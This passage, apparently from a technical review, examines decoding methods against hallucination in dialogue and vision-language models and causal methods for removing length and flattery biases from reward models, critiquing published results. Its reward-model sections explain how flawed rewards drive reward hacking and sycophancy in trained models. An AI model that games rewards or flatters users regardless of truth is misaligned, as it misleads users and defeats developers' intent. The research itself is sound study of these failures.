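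Yu and colleagues reduce λ as the reply grows because both runs read the same partial reply. The two inputs become more alike with each added word, and a full subtraction would cancel much of the model's ability to write. The method therefore acts mainly on the opening. A different opening can change everything after it, but the method does almost nothing to directly correct a wrong date in the tenth position.

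Full subtraction at the start can favor a meaningless token over the right one. If the right token has a probability of 0.90 with the history and 0.92 without it, its score at λ = 1 is −0.02. A meaningless token with probabilities of 0.01 and 0 scores 0.01, so it is chosen instead. CoDA, the decoding remedy for overshadowed knowledge, excludes such tokens by requiring a minimum probability, but the published rule for dialogue has no such minimum.

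### False replies in a dataset and in live chats

Yu and colleagues tested the method on two Chinese models, GLM with 10 billion parameters and CTXL with 2.9 billion. The conversations came from KdConv, a dataset of chats about films, music and travel. Three annotators judged whether each response was factual, false or generic, meaning that it contained no real information. The table gives percentages of responses:

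| Model | Factual | Generic | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, ordinary decoding | 46.11 | 20.21 | 38.95 |
| GLM, counterfactual decoding | 61.65 | 21.02 | 17.33 |
| CTXL, ordinary decoding | 23.86 | 26.40 | 49.75 |
| CTXL, counterfactual decoding | 36.04 | 33.50 | 30.45 |

False responses fell by more than half for GLM and by almost 40% for CTXL. GLM's share of generic responses barely changed, so vaguer answers don't explain its drop. CTXL's share of generic responses rose by 7 percentage points. The percentages in the table's first row add up to 105, so at least one is wrong. If the factual and generic shares are right, the ordinary GLM gave false responses 33.7% of the time, and the method still cut that rate by about half.

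The improvement was much smaller in live chats. Fifty people talked with GLM with and without the method, and another fifty rated the replies. The hallucination score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 15%, from 0.226 to 0.191. If the score is the share of replies with a factual error, the method prevented about one error in every 29 replies. Contradictions of the earlier conversation fell more, from 0.137 to 0.095, which makes sense because the method strengthens the influence of the conversation history. Ratings for coherence and informativeness dropped by about 1% or less.

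Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. The live system used a different knowledge base, and people could steer the conversation. The raters also scored each reply for factual errors instead of sorting it into three categories. GLM's error rate was lower in the live chats to begin with, perhaps because ordinary conversation contains fewer factual claims. The live result probably better reflects what users would notice.

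In a separate online trial with more than 300 participants, conversations averaged 32.3 rounds with the method and 30.5 without it. Yu and colleagues interpret longer conversations as a sign of trust, but people may also talk longer when they haven't got what they wanted.

The trial took place in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. Developers have since put much more effort into training models to follow instructions and use supplied documents. Newer models may therefore make fewer of the mistakes that the subtraction removes, but the subtraction still requires a second run.

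### Objects that are not in the picture

Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, can make a similar mistake called object hallucination, where they mention objects that are absent from the image. This is a faithfulness hallucination in which the output is unfaithful to an image rather than a source text. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, which the language model processes much as it processes tokens.

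*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the mistake to two kinds of correlation. One comes from text, where bananas are usually yellow or green. When the researchers added noise to a picture of a black banana, the model gave "black" a lower probability and favoured the usual colours. The other comes from training images, where some objects often appear together. With noisy images, models more often named objects that commonly accompany a dining table, whether or not they were in the picture.

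Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) is an earlier form of the same subtraction. The second run receives the image with random noise added, so it has to rely more on these correlations. The method works with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

score(y) = (1 + α) logit(y | image) − α logit(y | noisy image).

With α = 1, this makes a token's new probability proportional to p²/q. For the birth years in the dialogue example, p²/q is 0.40²/0.10 = 1.6 for the actor and 0.45²/0.40 = 0.51 for the director, so the actor's year again scores higher. Unlike λ, α stays the same throughout the answer. A plausibility constraint allows only tokens that, given the clear image, are at least 10% as probable as the most likely token.

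The main test was POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "yes" for half of them. In the random setting, the absent objects are chosen at random, while in the adversarial setting they are things that often occur with the objects in the picture. Leng and colleagues report accuracy and recall, the share of present objects that get a "yes". The rate of false "yes" answers, which is the hallucination rate, follows from these:

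false "yes" rate = 1 − 2 × accuracy + recall.

| Model and setting (MSCOCO images) | Accuracy | "Yes" for present objects | "Yes" for absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 83.3% → 87.7% | 72.8% → 83.3% | 6.2% → 7.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 79.0% → 80.9% | 72.8% → 83.3% | 14.8% → 21.5% |
| Qwen-VL, random | 84.7% → 88.6% | 72.8% → 81.9% | 3.3% → 4.6% |
| InstructBLIP, random | 80.7% → 84.5% | 79.2% → 79.3% | 17.8% → 10.3% |

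Accuracy rose in every row, but hallucinations also rose in the LLaVA and Qwen rows. Those two models became more accurate because they answered "yes" more often when the object was present. Only InstructBLIP answered "yes" less often when the object was absent.

### Contrastive gains under stricter tests

The baseline in those experiments was direct sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. A model that gives "no" a probability of 91% will answer "yes" 9% of the time. Greedy decoding avoids such errors without a second run. The plausibility constraint also avoids them in this case, because it removes "yes", which has less than a tenth of the probability of "no".

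Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, therefore compared VCD with greedy decoding. On random MSCOCO questions, VCD still raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%, because LLaVA had answered "yes" too rarely, 39.2% of the time, and VCD raised this to 46.4%. With a noisy image the model mostly answered "no", so subtracting that run's output pushed the answers towards "yes". On adversarial questions about another set of images, GQA, LLaVA already answered "yes" too often. VCD made this worse, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

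Yin and colleagues then tried two sham treatments that give the model no information about the image. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave 87.6% on the random MSCOCO questions. Changing every close decision to "yes" gave 89.6%, better than VCD.

VCD can also push a model away from "yes", as *HALC*'s (2024) results for MiniGPT-4 show. In the random setting, the model said "yes" to almost everything with greedy decoding. VCD reduced its "yes" answers for absent objects from 76% to 55%, but also reduced its correct "yes" answers from 98% to 76%. Accuracy was 61.0% with greedy decoding and 60.3% with VCD, so here too VCD moved the answers in one direction without making the model better at telling present objects from absent ones.

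Yes-or-no questions may be a poor test of a method meant for descriptions. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, also asked three models to describe 500 images. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object, a measure called CHAIR-S:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
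|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with only the plausibility constraint | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The constraint alone did better than the constraint and the subtraction together, and greedy decoding did best. In another test on LLaVA, Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtracted difference with random noise that matched its average and spread. The rate was 51.4%, again lower than with VCD.

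They also tested whether the subtraction distinguishes LLaVA's false "yes" answers from its correct ones. From the eighth layer onwards, a linear probe could detect whether an object was in the image, so the information was available. But how far VCD shifted the model away from "yes" separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.523, about chance. For 96.5% of the false answers, VCD shifted the model further towards "yes". One reason is that the run on the noisy image still contains much of the information about which objects are present, so the subtraction cancels it.

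Two related methods had higher AUROCs. Contrasting the real prompt with a misleading instruction gave 0.639, and contrasting the full image with its least informative parts gave 0.691. Bendre and colleagues regard both signals as too weak to be useful, because whether an answer was a hallucination explained less than 3% of the variation in the size of the push. Adding the same constant to the "yes" score for every question gave higher accuracy than any of the three methods. The layer analysis covers only one model and one benchmark, but the caption results hold for all three models.

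*ClearSight* (2025) notes that contrastive decoding greatly slows the model down by requiring a second run, and that it can make the text less coherent by subtracting what the model has learned about language.

The dialogue method needs a sham control as well. One could give the second run an unrelated conversation instead of an empty history. If this reduced false replies just as much, the improvement would not depend on removing the influence of the retrieved text.

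### CausalMM and altered attention

Other researchers have kept the subtraction but derived it from a causal graph. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) introduce CausalMM in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The method alters the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes. They treat the knowledge stored in the vision encoder and the language model as a confounder because, in their graph, it influences both attention and output.

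The second run replaces the attention weights with random, uniform or reversed ones, or shuffles them across the image. If ℓ is the normal logit and ℓ_v and ℓ_t are the logits with altered visual and language attention, a token's score is

ℓ + γ[(ℓ − ℓ_v) + (ℓ − ℓ_t)],

where γ sets the strength. With only one of the two terms, this is the VCD formula with a different second run. The graph doesn't supply any further adjustment, because the weights of a finished model are fixed and so cannot confound attention and output. Altering the attention is still a real intervention, so the difference in logits does measure an effect of attention on the output.

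Guanyu Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 5.37% on POPE and improvements of up to 65.3% on VLind-Bench, which measures how much models rely on language patterns. But they used direct sampling throughout, and their method includes a plausibility constraint, so the POPE result could have the same explanation as VCD's. A comparison with greedy decoding and with the constraint alone would show whether it does.

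### COAD adds an object detector

In *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to correct the model's information about the image instead of corrupting it. Their method is called Causal Object-Aware Decoding, or COAD. It has four steps:

1. An object detector examines the image and gives each category a probability. For a photograph of someone cutting a pizza, it gave 0.89 for pizza, 0.18 for knife and 0.09 for fork.
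2. The developers fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 with these probabilities as an extra input. During this training they sometimes add slight noise to the embeddings of the earlier text, so that the model relies on it less.
3. For each new token, the original and the fine-tuned model both make a prediction.
4. The method multiplies the fine-tuned prediction by 1 + α and subtracts α times the original one.

In the causal graph, S is the image, x is the text so far, y is the next token, and z is the model's object beliefs, meaning which objects it treats as present. S influences z, and S, z and x all influence y. S and z also influence x, so z is a confounder of x and y. If the model wrongly treats a fork as present, that error can affect both the text so far and the next token.

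The subtraction in step 4 comes from a separate assumption. Tan and colleagues imagine an oracle, an ideal model that always gives the right probabilities, and suppose that the fine-tuned model is a mixture of the oracle and the original:

P_fine-tuned = g P_oracle + (1 − g) P_original.

Solving for the oracle gives

P_oracle = (1 + α) P_fine-tuned − α P_original, with α = 1/g − 1.

This assumption is hard to accept. Tan and colleagues set α to 1.5 for captions and 0.1 for POPE, which implies that the same fine-tuned model is 40% oracle when it writes captions and 91% oracle when it answers yes-or-no questions. With g = 0.4, the fine-tuned probability of a token could never fall below 60% of the original one. If fine-tuning cut the probability of "fork" from 0.5 to 0.1, the formula would give the oracle a probability of 2.5 × 0.1 − 1.5 × 0.5 = −0.5. In practice, the method subtracts logits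 instead of probabilities. This avoids negative probabilities, but the formula no longer follows from the mixture.

### What do(x) changes

Tan and colleagues describe their aim as replacing the ordinary prediction with P(y | do(x), z). Keep the image fixed and leave it out of the notation. The graph then implies

P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z).

An intervention on x removes the factor P(x | z). Dividing what remains by P(z) gives

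P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z).

The two sides are equal because z blocks every back-door path between x and y. Once the model has z as an input, its ordinary prediction is also the interventional prediction.

A difference can arise only when z is uncertain. In that case,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), whereas P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x).

The intervention keeps the earlier text from changing the probability that an object is present. Suppose the detector gives a 0.09 probability that the image contains a fork, but the model raises this to 0.60 because the caption so far mentions a knife. Suppose the next word is "fork" with probability 0.5 if there is a fork and 0.02 if there isn't. Ordinary conditioning then gives the word "fork" a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.31. The intervention keeps the detector's 0.09, so the probability is 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.91 × 0.02 = 0.06.

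This is a good reason to take z from the image alone. Ortega and colleagues similarly argue that a model should not treat its own text as evidence. However, x also includes the user's prompt, which may be real evidence. For example, someone who asks what is lying next to the knife has probably seen a knife.

COAD as tested doesn't calculate the sum. To save time, it gives the fine-tuned model the whole list of detector probabilities as a single input. That list depends only on the image, so it is the same with or without the intervention, and both formulas reduce to one ordinary prediction. Importantly, the detector never uses the caption. This could be called an intervention on z, because it replaces the model's own information about objects with the detector's. One of Tan and colleagues' diagrams has an arrow from the earlier text to z, but do(x) would leave that arrow in place because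 it removes only the arrows into x.

Their own evidence also suggests that the error can begin before the model writes anything. When LLaVA was given a picture of a skateboarder, a linear probe on its representation of the image found a high probability of a bench, though the picture contained none, and LLaVA then mentioned two benches.

### Where COAD's improvement comes from

Tan and colleagues tested COAD on captions for MSCOCO images. The last column shows CHAIR-I, the percentage of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. OPERA is an earlier method that penalises overconfident tokens.

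| Method | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among those mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 29.6% | 9.9% |
| VCD | 32.5% | 11.4% |
| OPERA | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning without the detector, then subtraction | 18.1% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuning with the detector, no subtraction | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| COAD | 5.3% | 3.4% |

VCD again did worse than the ordinary model. COAD had the lowest rates, and a switch to greedy decoding can explain little of its advantage, because the baseline was already close to greedy. The baseline used a temperature of 0.2, which makes a token that was twice as probable as another 32 times as probable.

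Fine-tuning with the detector accounts for 18.8 points of the 24.3-point drop in the share of captions that mention an absent object, and the subtraction accounts for the other 5.5. The detector also gives COAD an advantage over the rival decoding methods, which lacked this information. The detector categories in the published examples are MSCOCO categories, and CHAIR counts only objects from that list. The scores therefore provide little evidence about objects the detector has no category for.

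Caption length may explain part of the improvement too. CHAIR counts false mentions and gives no credit for describing more of the image, so a model can improve its score by writing less. In nine pairs of captions that Tan and colleagues publish as case studies, COAD's is a single sentence each time, while LLaVA's has two or three. The subtraction would strengthen any such tendency. In logits,

(1 + α) fine-tuned − α original = original + (1 + α)(fine-tuned − original),

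so with α = 1.5 the method multiplies every change from fine-tuning by 2.5, including any preference for short captions. Comparing captions of equal length, or counting the real objects mentioned, would show how much of the improvement remains.

On MMHal-Bench, a set of varied questions about images, GPT-4 judged that 52% of COAD's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 68% of LLaVA's. COAD generated about 10 tokens a second, while LLaVA generated 24 and VCD generated 8.

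On POPE, which asks whether an object is present in an image, COAD barely differed from ordinary LLaVA. Both had 89.0% accuracy in the random setting, and in the adversarial setting COAD had 79.8% to LLaVA's 78.8%. Tan and colleagues also tried a version without fine-tuning, which puts the detector's findings directly into the prompt. Its F1 scores in the random, popular (absent but common objects) and adversarial settings were 95.4, 90.0 and 85.8, well above the 89.0, 85.8 and 81.2 of COAD, the full causal method. However, this version was less reliable for captions and more sensitive to the detector's mistakes.

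## Removing length and flattery from reward models

Counterfactual decoding corrects a trained model's output each time it generates text. Developers can also intervene earlier, by correcting the reward model whose scores steer post-training. A flawed reward model can train a language model to favour falsehoods. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer correctly explains that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The other is longer, uses bold text and attributes the change to an invented "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer higher (−3.0312, against −3.0468 for the true one).

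### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person or an AI judge preferred. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

where r is the reward. Training adjusts r to minimise the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). Equal rewards correspond to a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 to a 73% chance. By this formula, FsfairX gave the false answer about leaves a 50.4% chance, so it was almost indifferent between the two.

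Any feature that predicts the labels can lower this loss, whether or not it makes an answer better. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two answers 60% of the time because longer answers look more thorough. A reward model given only length as input would learn to score the longer answer log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. More labels of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the preference for length.

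The next stage of training can turn this mild preference into a strong one. The language model π learns to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL term measures how far π has moved from its starting point, π_ref. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 58. A model that used to write the long version half the time would now write it 98% of the time. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what its developers wanted. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users regardless of the truth, can grow in the same way if annotators like to hear that they are right.

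### Deriving the independence condition

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply counterfactual invariance to this problem, requiring that the reward stay the same if only a non-causal factor changes. Their causal graph has four variables: a spurious factor Z (such as length), the prompt and response together (T), the true reward R and the preference label L. Z influences T, T determines R, and R influences L. Another arrow from Z to L represents annotators' bias.

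That arrow means length is a real cause of the label. It is spurious only relative to R, the reward people would give if they judged as the developer thinks they should. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote that defines the "true" causal relationship as what the user believes to be true. Preference data alone therefore can't show which factors belong in Z.

Since T(z), the same response at a different length z, is rarely available, the derivation looks for a condition that observed data can test:

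1. Let T^(Z,⊥) be the part of T that Z does not affect. A reward model f is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on this part alone.
2. If Z and T^(Z,⊥) have no common cause and no selection links them, they are independent.
3. A function of something independent of Z is itself independent of Z.

The output of an invariant reward model, f(T), must therefore be independent of Z, written f(T) ⊥ Z. At the second step, the published text refers to the part of T that does not affect the label, but it should refer to the part that Z does not affect for the argument to hold.

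Rewards can be independent of length without being invariant to it. Suppose half of all prompts ask for summaries and half for stories, with long and short responses equally common for both. A reward model gives 1 to short summaries and long stories and 0 to everything else. Long and short responses each score 1 half the time, so the rewards are independent of length. Yet changing any response from short to long, or from long to short, flips its reward. Wang and colleagues describe independence as necessary but not sufficient for invariance, and use it to narrow the set of reward models that training can reach.

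To enforce it, they sort responses into M bins by length, or by another spurious factor, and minimise

preference loss + λ Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′),

where the sum covers all pairs of bins. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) searches a family of functions for the one whose average differs most between two groups, and squares that difference. If the family contained only the reward itself, and short, medium and long responses had average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the three pairs would contribute 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.74. Larger families also detect differences in spread and shape.

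### Flattery, length, topics and demographics

In the flattery experiment, every prompt was a question followed by "I think the answer is … but I'm really not sure". The researchers put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred response with probability 80% and before the rejected one with probability 20%. They trained Llama 3 8B with each reward model, sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. This share was 93% with an ordinary reward model, 63% with the independence penalty and 20% with a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses.

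The conditional version should do better because the quality of a response influenced whether the researchers inserted the phrase, which breaks the assumption in the derivation's second step. As with the film reviews, unconditional independence can penalise a model that makes no mistakes. A reward model that gave 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one would average 0.8 with the phrase and 0.2 without it. Among preferred responses alone, it would give 1 with or without the phrase, so it would pass the conditional test.

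Counting only prompts where all 50 responses contain the phrase also makes the improvement look larger. If every response had the same independent chance p of containing the phrase, all 50 would contain it with probability p⁵⁰. A drop from 93% to 20% would then require p to fall only from 99.8% to 96.8%. Prompts differ, so the real drop may have been larger. More importantly, the user's suggested answer was always correct, so the experiment measured a verbal habit, not whether the model agrees with wrong answers.

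In another experiment, Wang and colleagues filtered datasets of Yelp, IMDB and Amazon reviews so that all positive reviews in each dataset concerned one topic, such as food, and then trained models to classify sentiment. The table averages their results over three topics per dataset. Bias measures how much the presence of a topic changes the model's classification, and accuracy is the share of reviews mentioning the topic that the model classifies correctly.

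| Dataset | Bias: ordinary | Bias: independence | Bias: conditional | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: independence | Accuracy: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| IMDB | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 74% | 88% | 58% |
| Amazon shoes | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 67% | 65% | 82% |

Bias fell in every case, but low bias doesn't always mean a classifier is good, since one that guessed at random would have no bias. On IMDB, the conditional version had the lowest bias but an accuracy of only 58%. Neither version was consistently better, so a developer would have to try both.

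Wang and colleagues report that their method balanced win rate and length better than an ordinary reward model with a simple length penalty. With a larger λ, the reward model ranked shorter responses higher. They also tested whether decisions, such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant, varied with age, race and gender. The average effect of these attributes was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional version and 0.058 with the independence penalty. But when prompts only implied gender, its effect was larger with the conditional version (0.264) than with the ordinary model (0.181).

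### Crome's better, worse and tied answers

The independence penalty requires a developer to name the spurious factor in advance. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid this by naming the causal attributes instead. Their method, Crome, uses a large language model to list what makes an answer to a given question good, such as factuality and relevance, and then to rewrite existing answers so that one attribute is better or worse. Each rewrite forms a training pair with its original, and the better answer gets the preference label. This resembles counterfactually augmented data, except that a model does the rewriting.

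A rewrite often changes more than intended. An answer with more facts in it, for instance, also tends to be longer. Crome therefore takes the same two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference in reward. It is lowest, at 0.69, when Δ = 0 and rises to 0.81 when Δ = 1.

Suppose the reward is a × (relevant facts) + b × (length), and the better answer has one more relevant fact and one more unit of length. Training on the original pair pushes a + b above zero. When the same answers are paired with an unrelated question, neither contains relevant facts, so their rewards differ by b, and labelling them a tie pushes b towards zero. This argument assumes the reward is additive. A reward model could learn to reward length only in relevant answers, and these ties would not correct that.

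Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, the estimation error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that causal attributes do not affect spurious ones. This assumption fails in their own example, where the clarity of an answer (a causal attribute) changes its length (a spurious one).

They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B with Bradley–Terry training. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs to the data.

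| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Hard chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Safety accounted for all of Crome's lead over RRM here, since Crome was slightly behind on the average of the other three categories. In a model that compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one, Crome led in every category and averaged 87.8% to RRM's 82.5%. On reWordBench, which paraphrases the test items or adds irrelevant text, this version of Crome beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 types of change.

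Some of the benefit probably comes from the rewriter's knowledge. With a weaker rewriter, Gemma-3-27B, the lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method itself matters. This is plausible, but Gemma-3-27B is still three times the size of the model it helped to train.

They also used each reward model to choose the best of N answers, and GPT-4 compared the chosen answers. At N = 4, Crome's choice won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's choice and lost 14%. At N = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. The gap widens because the two reward models pick the same or equally good answers less often. Among comparisons with a winner, Crome won 67% at both values of N.

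### CausalRM and the split representation

Crome needs a language model to say which attributes matter. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate them automatically inside the reward model. Their method, CausalRM, turns the network's representation h of a prompt and response into two vectors, z_c for causal factors and z_nc for non-causal ones. Training combines four pressures:

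- A reward head predicts preferences from z_c alone.
- A decoder reconstructs h from both vectors, so the two together must retain its information.
- A penalty pulls each vector towards random noise, which limits how much it can carry.
- An adversary tries to predict preferences from z_nc, and the network learns to make it fail.

This design does not fully match its causal description, because the objective separates features that predict the labels from features that don't, rather than causal features from non-causal ones. A spurious feature is a problem because it predicts preferences in the training data. If annotators favour long answers, length helps the adversary, so the objective favours removing length from z_nc. It equally favours putting length in z_c, where it improves the predicted preferences. Only the noise penalty discourages spurious features in z_c, and it discourages good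 features equally.

The method still performed well in a test with a planted shortcut. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each. The table compares accuracy on dialogue with that of the same kind of reward model trained and tested on unaltered data.

| Reward model | Familiar data, unaltered → altered | New data, unaltered → altered |
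|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% → 59.2% | 59.7% → 53.9% |
| GoalRM | 71.1% → 62.2% | 60.7% → 56.9% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% → 66.8% | 59.8% → 57.3% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% → 70.6% | 62.3% → 61.2% |

InfoRM, an earlier method, limits the information in the representation but doesn't split it. On familiar data, it lost 4 points while the ordinary model lost 11, so restricting information may account for much of CausalRM's robustness. Yang and colleagues call the planted phrase sycophantic, but it expresses no opinion about anything the user has said.

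On mathematical problems, CausalRM's average reward hardly varied with solution length. The average rewards from the other reward models varied much more and tended to be lower for longer solutions. Length bias can therefore favor either long or short answers, and a fixed penalty on long answers would have worsened the bias in these models.

### Holding neurons at their medians

Retraining a reward model for each newly discovered bias is expensive, so Shinoda and colleagues correct an already trained model by intervening on its neurons. Their method, CIRM, targets five features of style: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and the share of words copied from the prompt. For each feature, it ranks the neurons by the correlation between their activity and the feature in 500 examples. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, CIRM sets the neurons at both ends of the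 ranking to their median activity.

In their causal graph, the text x affects the reward both directly and through these neurons, m. Ordinary scoring compares total effects,

r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂)),

whereas CIRM compares controlled direct effects,

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*),

with m* the same for both answers. Confounding is not a concern in a fixed network, but the choice of neurons is. A neuron whose activity rises with length may also respond to detail or completeness, and other neurons may carry information about length that the method leaves alone.

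With CIRM, FsfairX gave the true answer about autumn leaves the higher score, −3.0625 against −3.1250. Over whole benchmarks, CIRM had only a slight effect on FsfairX. When the better answer in RewardBench was the shorter one, CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 78.0%. A simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% when the better answer was longer. CIRM altered fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in FsfairX, compared with 1.7% in GRM, a smaller reward model. GRM preferred the longer answer 54.9% of the time without CIRM and 51.7% with it, while the rate for FsfairX stayed at about 63%.

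### When a better benchmark score means a worse teacher

Shinoda and colleagues then tested the reward models by using them to choose training data. Each one picked the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. The researchers trained a language model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the usual loop of generating new answers and scoring them. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to its own, and the adjusted rate corrects for length. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

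| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Win rate | Adjusted win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | 89.0% | 68.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 7.45 |
| GRM with CIRM | 89.1% | 68.6% | 50.1% | 41.9% | 7.53 |
| FsfairX (7B) | 86.7% | 71.3% | 49.7% | 37.8% | 7.64 |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 89.7% | 73.0% | 46.9% | 44.0% | 7.60 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 86.8% | 71.2% | 51.2% | 39.5% | 7.62 |
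| INF (70B) | 96.6% | 75.0% | 49.6% | 40.6% | 7.42 |

INF was the most accurate on both reward benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, but using either small model with CIRM to train Llama worked at least as well as using INF by most measures. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that average accuracy on these benchmarks did not correlate with alignment scores. However, they compared only three reward models and their variants, and INF produced the highest win rate when used to train Gemma 2 instead of Llama. The gains with FsfairX are also uncertain, because CIRM hardly changed its preferences for length and formatting, which makes it unclear what CIRM improved, and a difference of 1.5 points in win rate could be chance.

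Yang and colleagues' results show a larger mismatch between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and its usefulness in training. On unfamiliar maths problems, InfoRM ranked pairs of solutions correctly 82.5% of the time and the ordinary reward model 83.0%. After training with InfoRM, however, the language model solved only 49.9% of the problems, compared with 83.1% after training with the ordinary reward model and 80.0% before either. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever answers score highest, so it can find flaws in a reward model that a benchmark's fixed set of answers never exposes.

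### Confounding between people and prompts

Preference data can mislead a reward model because of who judges which answers, as well as because of what annotators like. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, imagine medical experts and lay people who each write their own prompts and then judge the responses. Experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them. Expertise is a confounder because it influences both the prompt and the preference. A reward model trained on the combined data could learn to favour jargon in answers to all medical questions, including those from lay people.

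Developers could infer what people in general would prefer from observed preferences if there were no hidden confounders and the data satisfied positivity, as in back-door adjustment. Positivity here means that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also assume consistency, which means that the recorded label is the one the person would give to that pair of answers. No dataset can contain every possible text, so they replace positivity with two weaker assumptions: a limited set of features captures everything that affects the reward, and all combinations of those features occur. Assigning prompts to people at random would rule out confounding by expertise. Without random assignment, developers would have to record the confounder and adjust for it. Fokoué's proposal to apply back-door adjustment to reward models has the same requirement.

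In one experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. They then tested the reward models on new data with either the same correlation or a negative one.

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
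|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation in test | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation in test | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63. A reward model trained on it therefore has little chance to learn how to weigh truth against following instructions when the two conflict, such as when someone asks for five examples and only three exist.

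In another experiment, some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, every reward model scored below 55% on the other group's prompts, where 50% is chance. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts, and improved further with a network trained to keep the annotator's objective out of its shared representation. This method requires data on each annotator's objective, which real datasets seldom record.

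### Weighting ratings by how readers got their texts

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, study ratings of single texts instead of pairs. People who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them well, so ordinary ratings can make such posts look better liked than they are. Lin and colleagues want to maximise the average rating that a random person would give to a random text from language model f:

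V(f) = E[g(X)], with X drawn from f,

where g(x) is the average rating if everyone read x.

If researchers assign texts to readers at random, with known probabilities P_R(x), they can estimate this value by

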